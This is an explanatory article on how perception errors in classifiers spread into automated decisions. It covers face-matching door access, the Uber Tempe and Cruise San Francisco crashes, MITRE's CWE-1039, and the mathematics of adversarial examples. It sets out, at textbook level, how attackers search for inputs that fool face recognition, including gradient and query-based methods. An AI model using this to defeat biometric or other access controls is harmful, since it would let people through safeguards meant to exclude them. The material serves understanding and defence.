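# When misclassified inputs drive automated decisions: how perception errors spread, and how adversarial inputs gain access that should be denied

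## What does it mean for a perception output to feed a decision?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. It may label a photograph as a stop sign, or report that a face belongs to a particular employee. This output has no effect until something acts on it, and many systems connect it directly to an action. A face match unlocks a phone, a detected pedestrian makes a car brake, and the detected position of a button in a screenshot determines where a software agent clicks. In such systems, a wrong label can cause a wrong action, and a person who can produce the wrong label on purpose may gain something the system's owner meant to refuse them.

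The perception stage turns raw input (an image, a sound, a document, a screenshot) into a label, score or description. The decision stage uses that output to choose an action, such as unlocking, paying or braking. Every request must pass through the enforcement point, which finally allows or refuses the action.

### A server-room door

An invented company has a server room with a camera over the door, a face matcher, a rule listing who may enter, and an electric lock. Marta, a system administrator, is on the list. When she walks up, the camera captures an image, and the matcher extracts a set of numbers describing her face. The international standard vocabulary for biometrics calls these numbers biometric features (ISO/IEC, 2022). The matcher compares them with the features the company stored when each employee enrolled, and gives each comparison a similarity score, here between 0 and 1.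 Marta's record scores 0.91, and no other comes close. Because 0.91 is above the company's threshold of 0.80, the matcher outputs the label "Marta". A controller finds that label in the rule and signals the lock to open.

The camera and matcher are the perception stage, the controller with its rule is the decision stage, and the lock is the enforcement point, provided the room has no other way in. The image showed the corridor, the lighting and perhaps the edge of a sheet of paper around the face, but the rule receives only a name. The match score is lost too, so 0.81 and 0.99 both arrive as "Marta".

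A company could design the last step differently. ISO/IEC uses the term "biometric application decision" for a decision to act on the result of a biometric process. Such a decision can rest on a complex policy that also uses non-biometric data. For example, the controller might check the time of day or also require a badge, neither of which it does in the simple version.

The door system has to establish who someone is and decide whether that person may enter. With only a camera, it does the first by identification, searching all the stored records to find out who the person is. If Marta first held up a badge with her name on it, the system would instead perform authentication, comparing her face with one record to test her claim to be Marta. The *Glossary* for the digital identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as a process in which a claimant proves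 possession and control of an authenticator (such as a password or a cryptographic device) tied to an account, to show that they are the account's holder. With or without a badge, the system must still decide whether Marta may enter. This is authorisation, which NIST describes as a decision to grant access, typically automated "by evaluating a subject's attributes".

ISO/IEC and NIST use these terms differently. ISO/IEC deprecates "authentication" as a synonym for biometric recognition and calls the check of a claim "biometric verification". NIST reserves "verification" for the step in which an applicant for an account proves that a real-life identity is theirs. Anyone comparing two products' documentation has to check which usage each follows.

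Now suppose a courier named Owen walks up. The company has no record of him, but he resembles Marta, and his face scores 0.84 against her record. That is above the threshold, so the matcher outputs "Marta", the controller finds Marta on the list, and the door opens. The rule is correct, since Marta is allowed to enter. An auditor checking the list would find nothing to fix, and the entry log would show a visit by Marta. Security engineers call the controller a confused deputy because it used its authority to open the door for someone who lacks that authority.

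The door could also open for the wrong person if the company forgot to remove a former administrator from the list, even if the matcher identified him perfectly. A better camera would not prevent this, because the fault is in the authorisation rule. In Owen's case, the error lies in attaching a name to a face, which a better list of names would not fix.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Owen's entry is a false accept because the system accepted an input it should have refused. The opposite error, refusing an input it should have accepted, is a false reject. The system falsely rejects Marta one evening when half the corridor lights are out and her face scores only 0.72.

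The matcher accepts when the score *s* is at least the threshold *t*. Raising *t* can only turn acceptances into refusals, so false accepts never increase and false rejects never decrease. The matcher treats the three invented scores, all measured against Marta's record, as follows.

| Threshold | Marta, good light (0.91) | Marta, dim light (0.72) | Owen (0.84) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | opens | opens | opens | one false accept |
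| 0.80 | opens | stays shut | opens | one false accept, one false reject |
| 0.88 | opens | stays shut | stays shut | one false reject |

No threshold gets all three right, because Owen scores higher than Marta does in bad light. For a server room, the company would probably choose to turn Marta away in bad light rather than let Owen in. To make fewer mistakes overall, it would have to change the lighting, the camera or the matcher so that the scores separate the two people better.

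These terms describe what happens to the request, which doesn't always correspond to what happens inside the matcher. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* reports an example from Jim Wayman, the principal UK expert in the ISO group responsible for the vocabulary. Someone applies to register in a database and truthfully says they have never registered before. If the matcher makes a false match with an existing record, the system turns them away. The same kind of error that admitted Owen shuts out an honest applicant. At the server-room door, a false match does harm only when the matched name is on the list. Had the matcher taken Owen for a sales employee who is not on the list, the door would have stayed shut and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

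### Inputs made to deceive

Owen only walked up to a door, whereas an adversarial input is one that somebody makes or alters so that the perception stage produces a false output that benefits them. Research on attacks against machine learning often uses a narrower concept, the adversarial example, which NIST (2025) describes as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. The standard case is a picture with changes too slight for people to notice. A printed photograph of Marta would not be an adversarial example, since nobody has altered her features in it. It would still be an adversarial input in the broader sense, because the controller receives a false message that Marta is standing at the door, even though the matcher correctly identifies the face in the photograph as hers.

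Holding up that photograph is a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows a fake to a real sensor. NIST defines the term more broadly, as any presentation to the capture equipment that aims to interfere with the biometric system. In an injection attack, the attacker supplies false data directly to the software instead of the sensor's output. NIST gives the example of a forged video of a user. At the server-room door, the attacker would need access to the connection between the camera and the matcher, or to the computer that runs the matcher.

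A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is present at the point of capture. A check that relies on the camera's hardware cannot assess an injected image, because that image did not come from the camera. Rules for detecting injection are recent. Revision 4 of NIST's guidelines introduced requirements for it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the first working draft of an international standard for injection detection in April 2025.

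In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) fooled image classifiers without a physical object by projecting patterns of light into cameras from a distance. The projections exploited lens flare and automatic exposure control, and made classifiers report objects that were not there or misidentify ones that were. They tested the attack indoors and outdoors with a low-cost projector, three cameras and three image datasets. It caused misclassification in up to 100% of attempts, depending on the distance between projector and camera. The paper is concerned with systems that steer a vehicle around an obstacle or raise an alarm at an intruder, but its success rate measures wrong labels, not whether a vehicle swerved or an alarm failed to sound.

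An attacker also has to know which wrong label to aim for. Someone who wants to get into a server room needs a targeted misclassification, in which the matcher takes them for a chosen person, or at least for somebody on the authorised list, because the door stays shut for a face it cannot place. A banned visitor passing a camera that checks faces against a watchlist needs only evasion, which means not being recognised, so almost any wrong answer will do. Evasion is therefore usually easier, though how much easier depends on the matcher. Which of the two gives access depends on how the decision stage treats an unknown face, so the classifier's accuracy alone cannot determine it.

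NIST uses "evasion" differently, for every attack that alters the input to a model already in use, including attacks that aim at a chosen output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, with the training data or the model itself. An intruder who passes as Marta has therefore carried out an evasion attack in NIST's sense.

### MITRE's entry for the weakness

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of recurring kinds of flaw, or weaknesses, in software and hardware. Its entry for this situation is *CWE-1039*. An instance of a weakness in a particular product is called a vulnerability and has its own number in a separate register, CVE.

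CWE-1039 describes a product that uses an automated mechanism such as machine learning to recognise complex inputs, such as images or audio, but does not properly detect or handle inputs that somebody has modified or constructed to make it recognise the wrong thing. MITRE adds that when security-critical decisions rely on such classifications, any misclassification can introduce a vulnerability that lets attackers cause the wrong security decision. Some mistakes let nobody in, as when one matcher fails to recognise Marta in dim light or another takes Owen for a salesman. A classification error becomes a security problem when it changes the decision about a person or an object and an attacker can cause the error or wait for it to happen.

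The consequence most relevant to the door is that an attacker could bypass a protection mechanism. MITRE warns that when recognition is part of such a mechanism, an attacker may craft inputs that are "misinterpreted in a way that grants excess privileges". The catalogue lists the entry under two very general headings, Protection Mechanism Failure and Incorrect Comparison. Both fit, because the matcher compares wrongly and the lock therefore fails to protect. MITRE is unsure of the placement and suggests that the weakness might belong beside incorrect type conversion, the programming error of treating one kind of data as another.

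MITRE's *CWE-1039* dates from March 2018. In February 2024, the entry named speech and image recognition as the targeted technologies, gave altered road signs as its example, and listed excess privileges as the only consequence. The revision of 3 April 2025, one of the "major updates" in MITRE's *CWE Version 4.17 Now Available* (2025), changed the title, added disruption of service and leaks of private data to the consequences, and included detection methods and mitigations. It also added attacks on chatbots, including prompt injection, in which text supplied by an attacker overrides a language model's instructions. On 30 April 2026, with version 4.20 of the catalogue, MITRE added the first real-world example and placed the entry in a new category for weaknesses specific to AI. The catalogue moved to a new data format with version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October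 2026.

MITRE advises caution in using CWE-1039. The entry is a "Class", a weakness described in very abstract terms, and version 4.20 has no entries beneath it at the more concrete "Base" level, where a developer would expect to find specific methods of detection and prevention. In the 2024 text, MITRE still told users to look for a better fit among the entry's children. It now acknowledges that there are none at the Base level and suggests that the gap may reflect a lack of research on classification weaknesses in the software security community. CWE-1039 is the only Class among the four members of MITRE's new category, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. Two of the others concern generative AI by name, and the third concerns the prompting of language models. MITRE notes in the category that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

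People apply the label loosely. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a 2023 flaw in Cisco products that could let crafted file-transfer traffic bypass a network inspection engine. Cisco attributed the flaw to a fault in one module of the engine, and nothing in its description involves a learned classifier. A count of records under CWE-1039 would therefore be a poor measure of how often attackers fool machine perception.

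The same page also lists a case very similar to the server-room door. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in the biometric sign-in built into Windows. Microsoft assigned the flaw to CWE-1039 when it published the record on 8 April 2025. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, a machine-readable copy of the CWE entry, confirms by the number CVE-2025-26644 that this is the example MITRE added a year later. An attacker with no existing privileges could use the flaw to pass as someone else, but only locally and with considerable difficulty. Microsoft rated the severity at 5.1 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on the day of publication.

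That month's Windows update also changed how face sign-in works. Microsoft said in its release notes, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark*, that for enhanced security the colour camera now has to see a visible face. Users found that they could no longer sign in in dark rooms. The notes link to the spoofing flaw, but as heise online's *Windows* points out, Microsoft does not explicitly give it as the reason. If it was, Microsoft faced the same choice as the company with the server room did over Marta in the dim corridor, and it chose more false rejects to make a false accept harder to obtain.

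## How does one wrong classification spread through the stages after it?

In the server-room example, only a rule and a lock acted on the wrong name. Many automated systems have more stages. A driving system labels the objects around the car, predicts where each will go, plans a path between them, and then steers and brakes. A wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and then a bad plan, even when the prediction and planning software works as intended. The error can also disappear at a later stage and do no damage.

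### How an error travels

The door's rule never received the match score, and passing on only a label loses even more information when there are several possible labels. Suppose a car's detector gives an object on the road a 48% chance of being a plastic bag, a 45% chance of being a rock and 7% for everything else. If it passes on only the likeliest label, the planning software receives "plastic bag" and the car drives over the object. The planner never receives the 45% chance of a rock, which would have been a good reason to slow down. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world, that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass uncertainty to one another explicitly, so machines often continue when they should slow down or look again. This is a general judgement, and the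 survey gives no measured rate. Engineers can send the scores along with the label, but that helps only if the scores are reliable.

Designers also usually build each stage to treat its input as correct. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, call this the critical trust assumption of the driving pipeline. It is hard to avoid because a planner has no camera of its own and cannot redo the detector's work. Later stages may still run checks, but these tend not to test whether the original reading was right. If an invoice reader takes a smudged 1,000 for 7,000, the payment program may check only that the supplier is approved and that the account holds enough money, and then pay the 7,000.

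A wrong label can switch a system from one set of rules to another, while a small measurement error often has only a small effect. A car that overestimates a distance by 2%, for example, brakes slightly late. But if a sorting centre sends parcels labelled "battery" to a hand-packing area and parcels labelled "book" down a steep chute, a battery labelled "book" goes through every step meant for books, including the drop and the heavy stack at the bottom.

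Some errors affect how a system handles later images. Some face matchers update the stored record after each accepted visit to account for ageing or new glasses. If the company with the server room switched this on, Owen's visit would mix his features into Marta's record, and on his next visit he might score 0.88 instead of 0.84. Similarly, driving software uses a tracker to link detections from successive moments into a history of where an object has been. It estimates the object's speed and direction from this history, so one wrongly linked detection can distort the predicted path for some time afterwards.

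Other programs may also use the output for purposes nobody tested. The company might use its door log as a list of who is in the building during a fire. With Owen logged as Marta, firefighters would look for Marta, who is at home. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls such programs undeclared consumers, because the people who maintain a model may not know that anyone else depends on its output. If the company raises the door's threshold, it also changes the fire list. The paper calls this general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

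Finally, an action changes what the sensor records next. A delivery robot that misclassifies a shadow as a kerb turns away from it, and its camera then faces a wall. Another image of the pavement might have corrected the mistake. Ma and colleagues argue that small errors can grow in such loops until the machine does something dangerous, even though no single component has failed badly.

### How errors die out

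Most momentary errors in a video stream probably have no effect, because the software combines many frames. Suppose a program acts on a label only if it appears in at least three of the last five frames. If each frame had a 5% chance of carrying the same wrong label, independently of the others, three or more would be wrong about 0.12% of the time. In practice, the same glare may affect all five frames, and then combining them prevents far fewer errors. Waiting for three frames also delays the response. At 30 frames a second, the wait is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 45 mph travels two metres.

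A second sensor can correct the first. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. In one common arrangement, each sensor has its own detection software, and another program compares the resulting lists of objects. Khan and colleagues point out that the car then depends on this program too. When the camera and the lidar disagree, some rule has to resolve the conflict, and a bad rule can discard the correct reading.

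Physical limits also reduce the effects of errors. A mistaken brake command that lasts a twentieth of a second hardly slows a two-tonne car. A cleaning robot that mistakes a foot for open floor bumps it harmlessly if the robot's motor is weak.

When one component absorbs another's errors, the system becomes harder to repair because the faults may be hidden. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), using a program that writes captions for photographs. One component listed the things in the picture, another composed sentences from the list, and a third chose the best sentence. The researchers paid people to correct the output of individual components and measured how much the final captions improved. They warned that correcting an early component can make the whole system worse if engineers have adjusted the later ones to suppress its usual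 mistakes.

### The chain as a formula

For harm to follow from a perception error, the error has to happen, survive the next stage, lead to an action and then hurt somebody. The probability of all this is

P(harm) = P(error) × P(survives | error) × P(acts | error, survives) × P(injury | error, survives, acts)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability that the error survives the next stage if an error has occurred. A longer pipeline adds more factors. The formula covers only harm that starts with this error, so harm from a brake failure, for example, would need a separate chain of factors.

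A hypothetical driverless warehouse truck passes a person 100,000 times a year. It has a camera and a lidar, and it slows down if either detects someone.

| Step | Invented probability | Passes left |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the person | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| The lidar also misses, given the camera's miss | 0.10 | 100 |
| The truck keeps its speed, given both misses | 0.50 | 50 |
| The truck injures the person, given all of this | 0.02 | 1 |

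The product is 0.00001, or about one injury a year. The truck slows anyway in half of the double misses, perhaps because it is approaching a corner, and the person nearly always steps aside.

Suppose the lidar's manufacturer correctly states that it misses only 1% of people overall. Someone who put 0.01 in the second row would predict one injury in ten years, which is ten times too few. The lidar does much worse when the camera has failed, because dust causes both failures. For example, suppose there is dust in the air on 10% of passes, and each sensor misses 10% of people in dust and no one in clear air. Each sensor then misses 1% of people overall, but every camera miss happens in dust, where the lidar misses 10% of people. The last factor should also be estimated for dusty conditions, since a person in a dust cloud may not see the truck coming.

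Dust is one of many such shared causes. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) proposes sorting them by whether they originate in the machine, its surroundings or the object to be detected. Glare, for example, can originate in the surroundings when sunlight shines into a camera. Engineers would then model the chance of detecting a car under stated conditions, such as a certain density of fog, instead of quoting one average. The paper does not test the method on a working vehicle.

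### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, a Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed it from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

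Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. To predict where an object would go, the system combined the object's tracking history with a goal typical of its label. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally received the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" received no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

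| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
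| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, and a record of her positions would have shown this. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software still predicted a path parallel to the car's because of the goal it attached to that label. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

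At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner plotted a path to the right of the supposedly stationary object. By 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and a collision was imminent. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason, but in this case it delayed the response to a real person.

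When that one second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB's figures also show that the early mistakes used up the distance the car needed to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. At the speed it was then travelling, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had little more than 20 metres left.

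Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have compensated for the error, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their own software was driving. They did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

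The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The changing labels explain why the car did not brake in time, but they were one of several failures that led to the crash.

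Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, the one-second delay before braking, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put a second person in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

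### San Francisco, October 2023

In the second accident, the damaging error was about where the car had been hit. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian at a San Francisco intersection and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

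Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, with parts of the technical report blacked out. Neither firm was disinterested, and the legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. An academic analysis by Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on the same two reports, so it does not independently confirm their data.

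According to Exponent, the system had tracked and classified the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the classification became intermittent. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The system first sent braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before contact, and the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. To avoid hitting her, it would have had to start braking by the time she landed. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a human driver probably would not have avoided it.

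The car's response depended on software that worked out the point of impact from object positions recorded just before the collision. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her. A side impact called for the car to pull over in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

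The car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact and was moving again within a tenth of a second. It had misjudged the impact and chosen the wrong manoeuvre, but it was already in the outermost lane, so even that manoeuvre could have ended there. However, its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The car then reached 7.7 mph as it dragged the woman. Its left-hand camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. At 5.8 seconds after contact, the car registered a fault because one rear wheel's rotation differed too much from that of the others, and it began an immediate stop. It came to rest 3 seconds later. The system never recognised that a person was under the car.

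Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not affect the decision to pull over. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable person, so it put the woman in the most cautious category whatever her label. The error was in her recorded position. If Exponent is right, a better pedestrian classifier alone would not have kept the car still. Exponent added that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

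California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators, but found that in meetings they had relied on a video to show the dragging, without mentioning it aloud, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

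Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets and, on 2 November, filed a recall of 950 driving systems. According to the recall notice, the defect was that the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise said it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the October collision, and promised to install it before resuming driverless service. The driverless fleet was still off the road when Cruise filed the two reports in January 2024.

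## Why does a low average error rate not stop an attacker?

An error rate is the share of mistakes a classifier makes on the inputs it ordinarily receives. It describes unplanned events, such as the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco, or Owen getting into the server room because he happened to resemble Marta. A company can use it to estimate how often a stranger will get in by luck, but it is a poor guide to what happens when somebody chooses the input, because an attacker who finds one that works can use it again.

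### The average and the worst case

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. Let err(f(x), y) equal 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution D, for instance all the faces that pass the door's camera in a year. The expected error is

average error = E[err(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

where E is the average over D, so that common inputs count for more than rare ones. An attacker chooses from a different collection, A, which contains every input that this person could put in front of the sensor. The largest error over that collection is

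worst-case error = max err(f(x), y), over all (x, y) in A

Since err is always 0 or 1, the worst-case error is 1 if A contains even one input that fools the classifier. An input that turns up once in a billion visits adds almost nothing to the average error, but an attacker needs only one such input, provided the mistake it causes would open the door.

Researchers usually measure robustness to attack by taking ordinary inputs, changing each one as harmfully as they can within fixed limits, and averaging the results. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write this kind of quantity as E[max L(f(x + δ), y)]. The maximum is taken over the permitted changes δ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The result is still an average over the original inputs, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point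 out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, so a low value guarantees nothing about any particular input.

A classifier's error rate can be far higher on inputs an attacker has altered than on ordinary ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary images. After they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in the most damaging direction, it was wrong on 99%, although people can read such images without difficulty.

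Even a tiny error rate may not stop an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, where an attacker could reliably find mistakes in a model that misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. They had no proof that error rate is as tightly related to how easily an attacker can find mistakes when the inputs are photographs.

### Five tries at the door

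Suppose Marta's is the only name on the server room's list, the matcher has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and the lock allows five tries. If the tries are independent, a random stranger gets in with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. Now suppose an attacker brings an image crafted to pass as Marta, which works on 20% of tries. The 20% is invented. The probability that at least one of five tries succeeds is then

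1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about 67%, more than 1,300 times the stranger's chance. The stranger would need some 6,900 tries for an even chance of getting in, while the attacker passes that mark on the fourth. For comparison, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, report an 88% success rate for one attack on a face recognition system.

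If the company buys a matcher with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the stranger's chance falls to 0.005%. The attacker's chance might fall too, but the company cannot tell from the new rate by how much, because the manufacturer measured it on people who were not attacking.

Both calculations assume that the five tries are independent, which can overstate the chance of getting in. A stranger who shows the same face five times in the same light will get nearly the same score each time, so the stranger's true chance is probably closer to 0.01%. The crafted image might work in only one kind of light out of five. If the light in the corridor stays the same, five tries with that image are no better than one, and the attacker's chance is 20%. Unlike the stranger, though, the attacker can show a different image on each try.

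The stranger's chance also grows with the length of the list. With 40 names on it, five tries produce 200 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match rises to about 2%.

### How an attacker looks for the input

Researchers usually state the search for a targeted adversarial input as an optimisation problem:

choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the starting image, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the change to it, with one number per pixel. The target t is the label the attacker wants, and f now gives a score for every label instead of only the winner. The loss L is small when the score for t is high relative to the others. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, for example the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the maximum size allowed. The altered image x + δ must also be a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than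 white. For an intruder at the door, x could be a photograph of their own face and t would be "Marta".

An attack uses nearly the same mathematics as training. Training software uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change has the most effect, to adjust the model's internal weights and reduce the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker uses the gradient to adjust the image instead, leaving the weights unchanged.

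Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the problem slightly differently and looked for the smallest change that produces the label t. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they approximated it. They still found a barely visible change that worked for each image they tried, in every network they studied. Such changes made one well-known network label a series of photographs "ostrich", although it had recognised the originals correctly.

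Random changes cause far fewer errors than crafted ones. In the same paper, 51% of handwritten digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while crafted changes about one sixteenth as strong caused every digit to be misclassified. A tester who only adds random noise could therefore conclude that a classifier is robust when an attacker would defeat it every time.

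### Why harmful inputs lie so close to ordinary ones

One reason is that images have many pixels, and small changes to each can add up. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a classifier that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight.

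For example, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. If ε and m are both 0.01, the attacker raises the total by 1 while changing each pixel by only 1% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 0.01. The attacker's effect on the total grows in proportion to n, while the random effect grows only with the square root of n.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, much like the simple sum above. Early speculation had instead blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as improbable "pockets" scattered among ordinary inputs.

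*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this view, that a network is linear around an input. It found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The sum still shows how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain deep networks.

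Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They define a non-robust feature as a pattern that helps predict the right label in ordinary data but that a small change to the input can make misleading. A fine texture common in photographs of cats might be one. Training favours any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it.

To test this, they altered images slightly so that a standard classifier mislabelled them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then used the wrong labels to train a new network. To a person, the training set looked completely mislabelled. The new network still did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so the tiny alterations must have contained real information about cats. The theory also accounts for transfer, in which an input crafted against one model fools another, because two networks trained on similar data are likely to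 pick up the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might have other causes, and later work has questioned how much their theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial inputs that exploit non-robust features from those that exploit flaws peculiar to a single trained model, which they call adversarial bugs. They identified bugs by checking whether an input that fooled one network also changed the answers of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the inputs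 that transferred poorly went back to the correct label, whereas inputs from a standard attack kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Bugs are easily undone by such changes, so they would be of little use to an intruder holding a picture up to a camera.

In 2025, Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples. They propose that much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so an attacker who slightly activates many of them can produce a large false signal in another.

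In experiments on small artificial models, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Only the second effect could be tested in a real image classifier, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition there directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can also be vulnerable without it.

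*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this idea with the theory of non-robust features. According to the paper, a network trained to resist attacks abandons those features, so it has fewer to represent and packs them less tightly. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research, but an attacker's search for them works whether or not anyone knows why.

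### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who knows everything about a model, including its weights, can compute the gradient directly, but few people trying to get through a door would have that knowledge. If the system returns scores, an attacker can make a small change to the input, see whether the score rises, and use many such trials to work out a useful direction for further changes.

Yes-or-no answers, such as whether the door opened, reveal much less. According to Cao and colleagues, attackers without access to a model's internals usually need between 10,000 and a million queries to succeed with tiny pixel changes. Holding up that many pictures at a server-room door would attract attention. Their own attack used only yes-or-no answers and needed several orders of magnitude fewer queries, because it changed the colour of the light on a printed portrait. That required finding only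 three numbers instead of one for every pixel, but anyone standing nearby could see the change.

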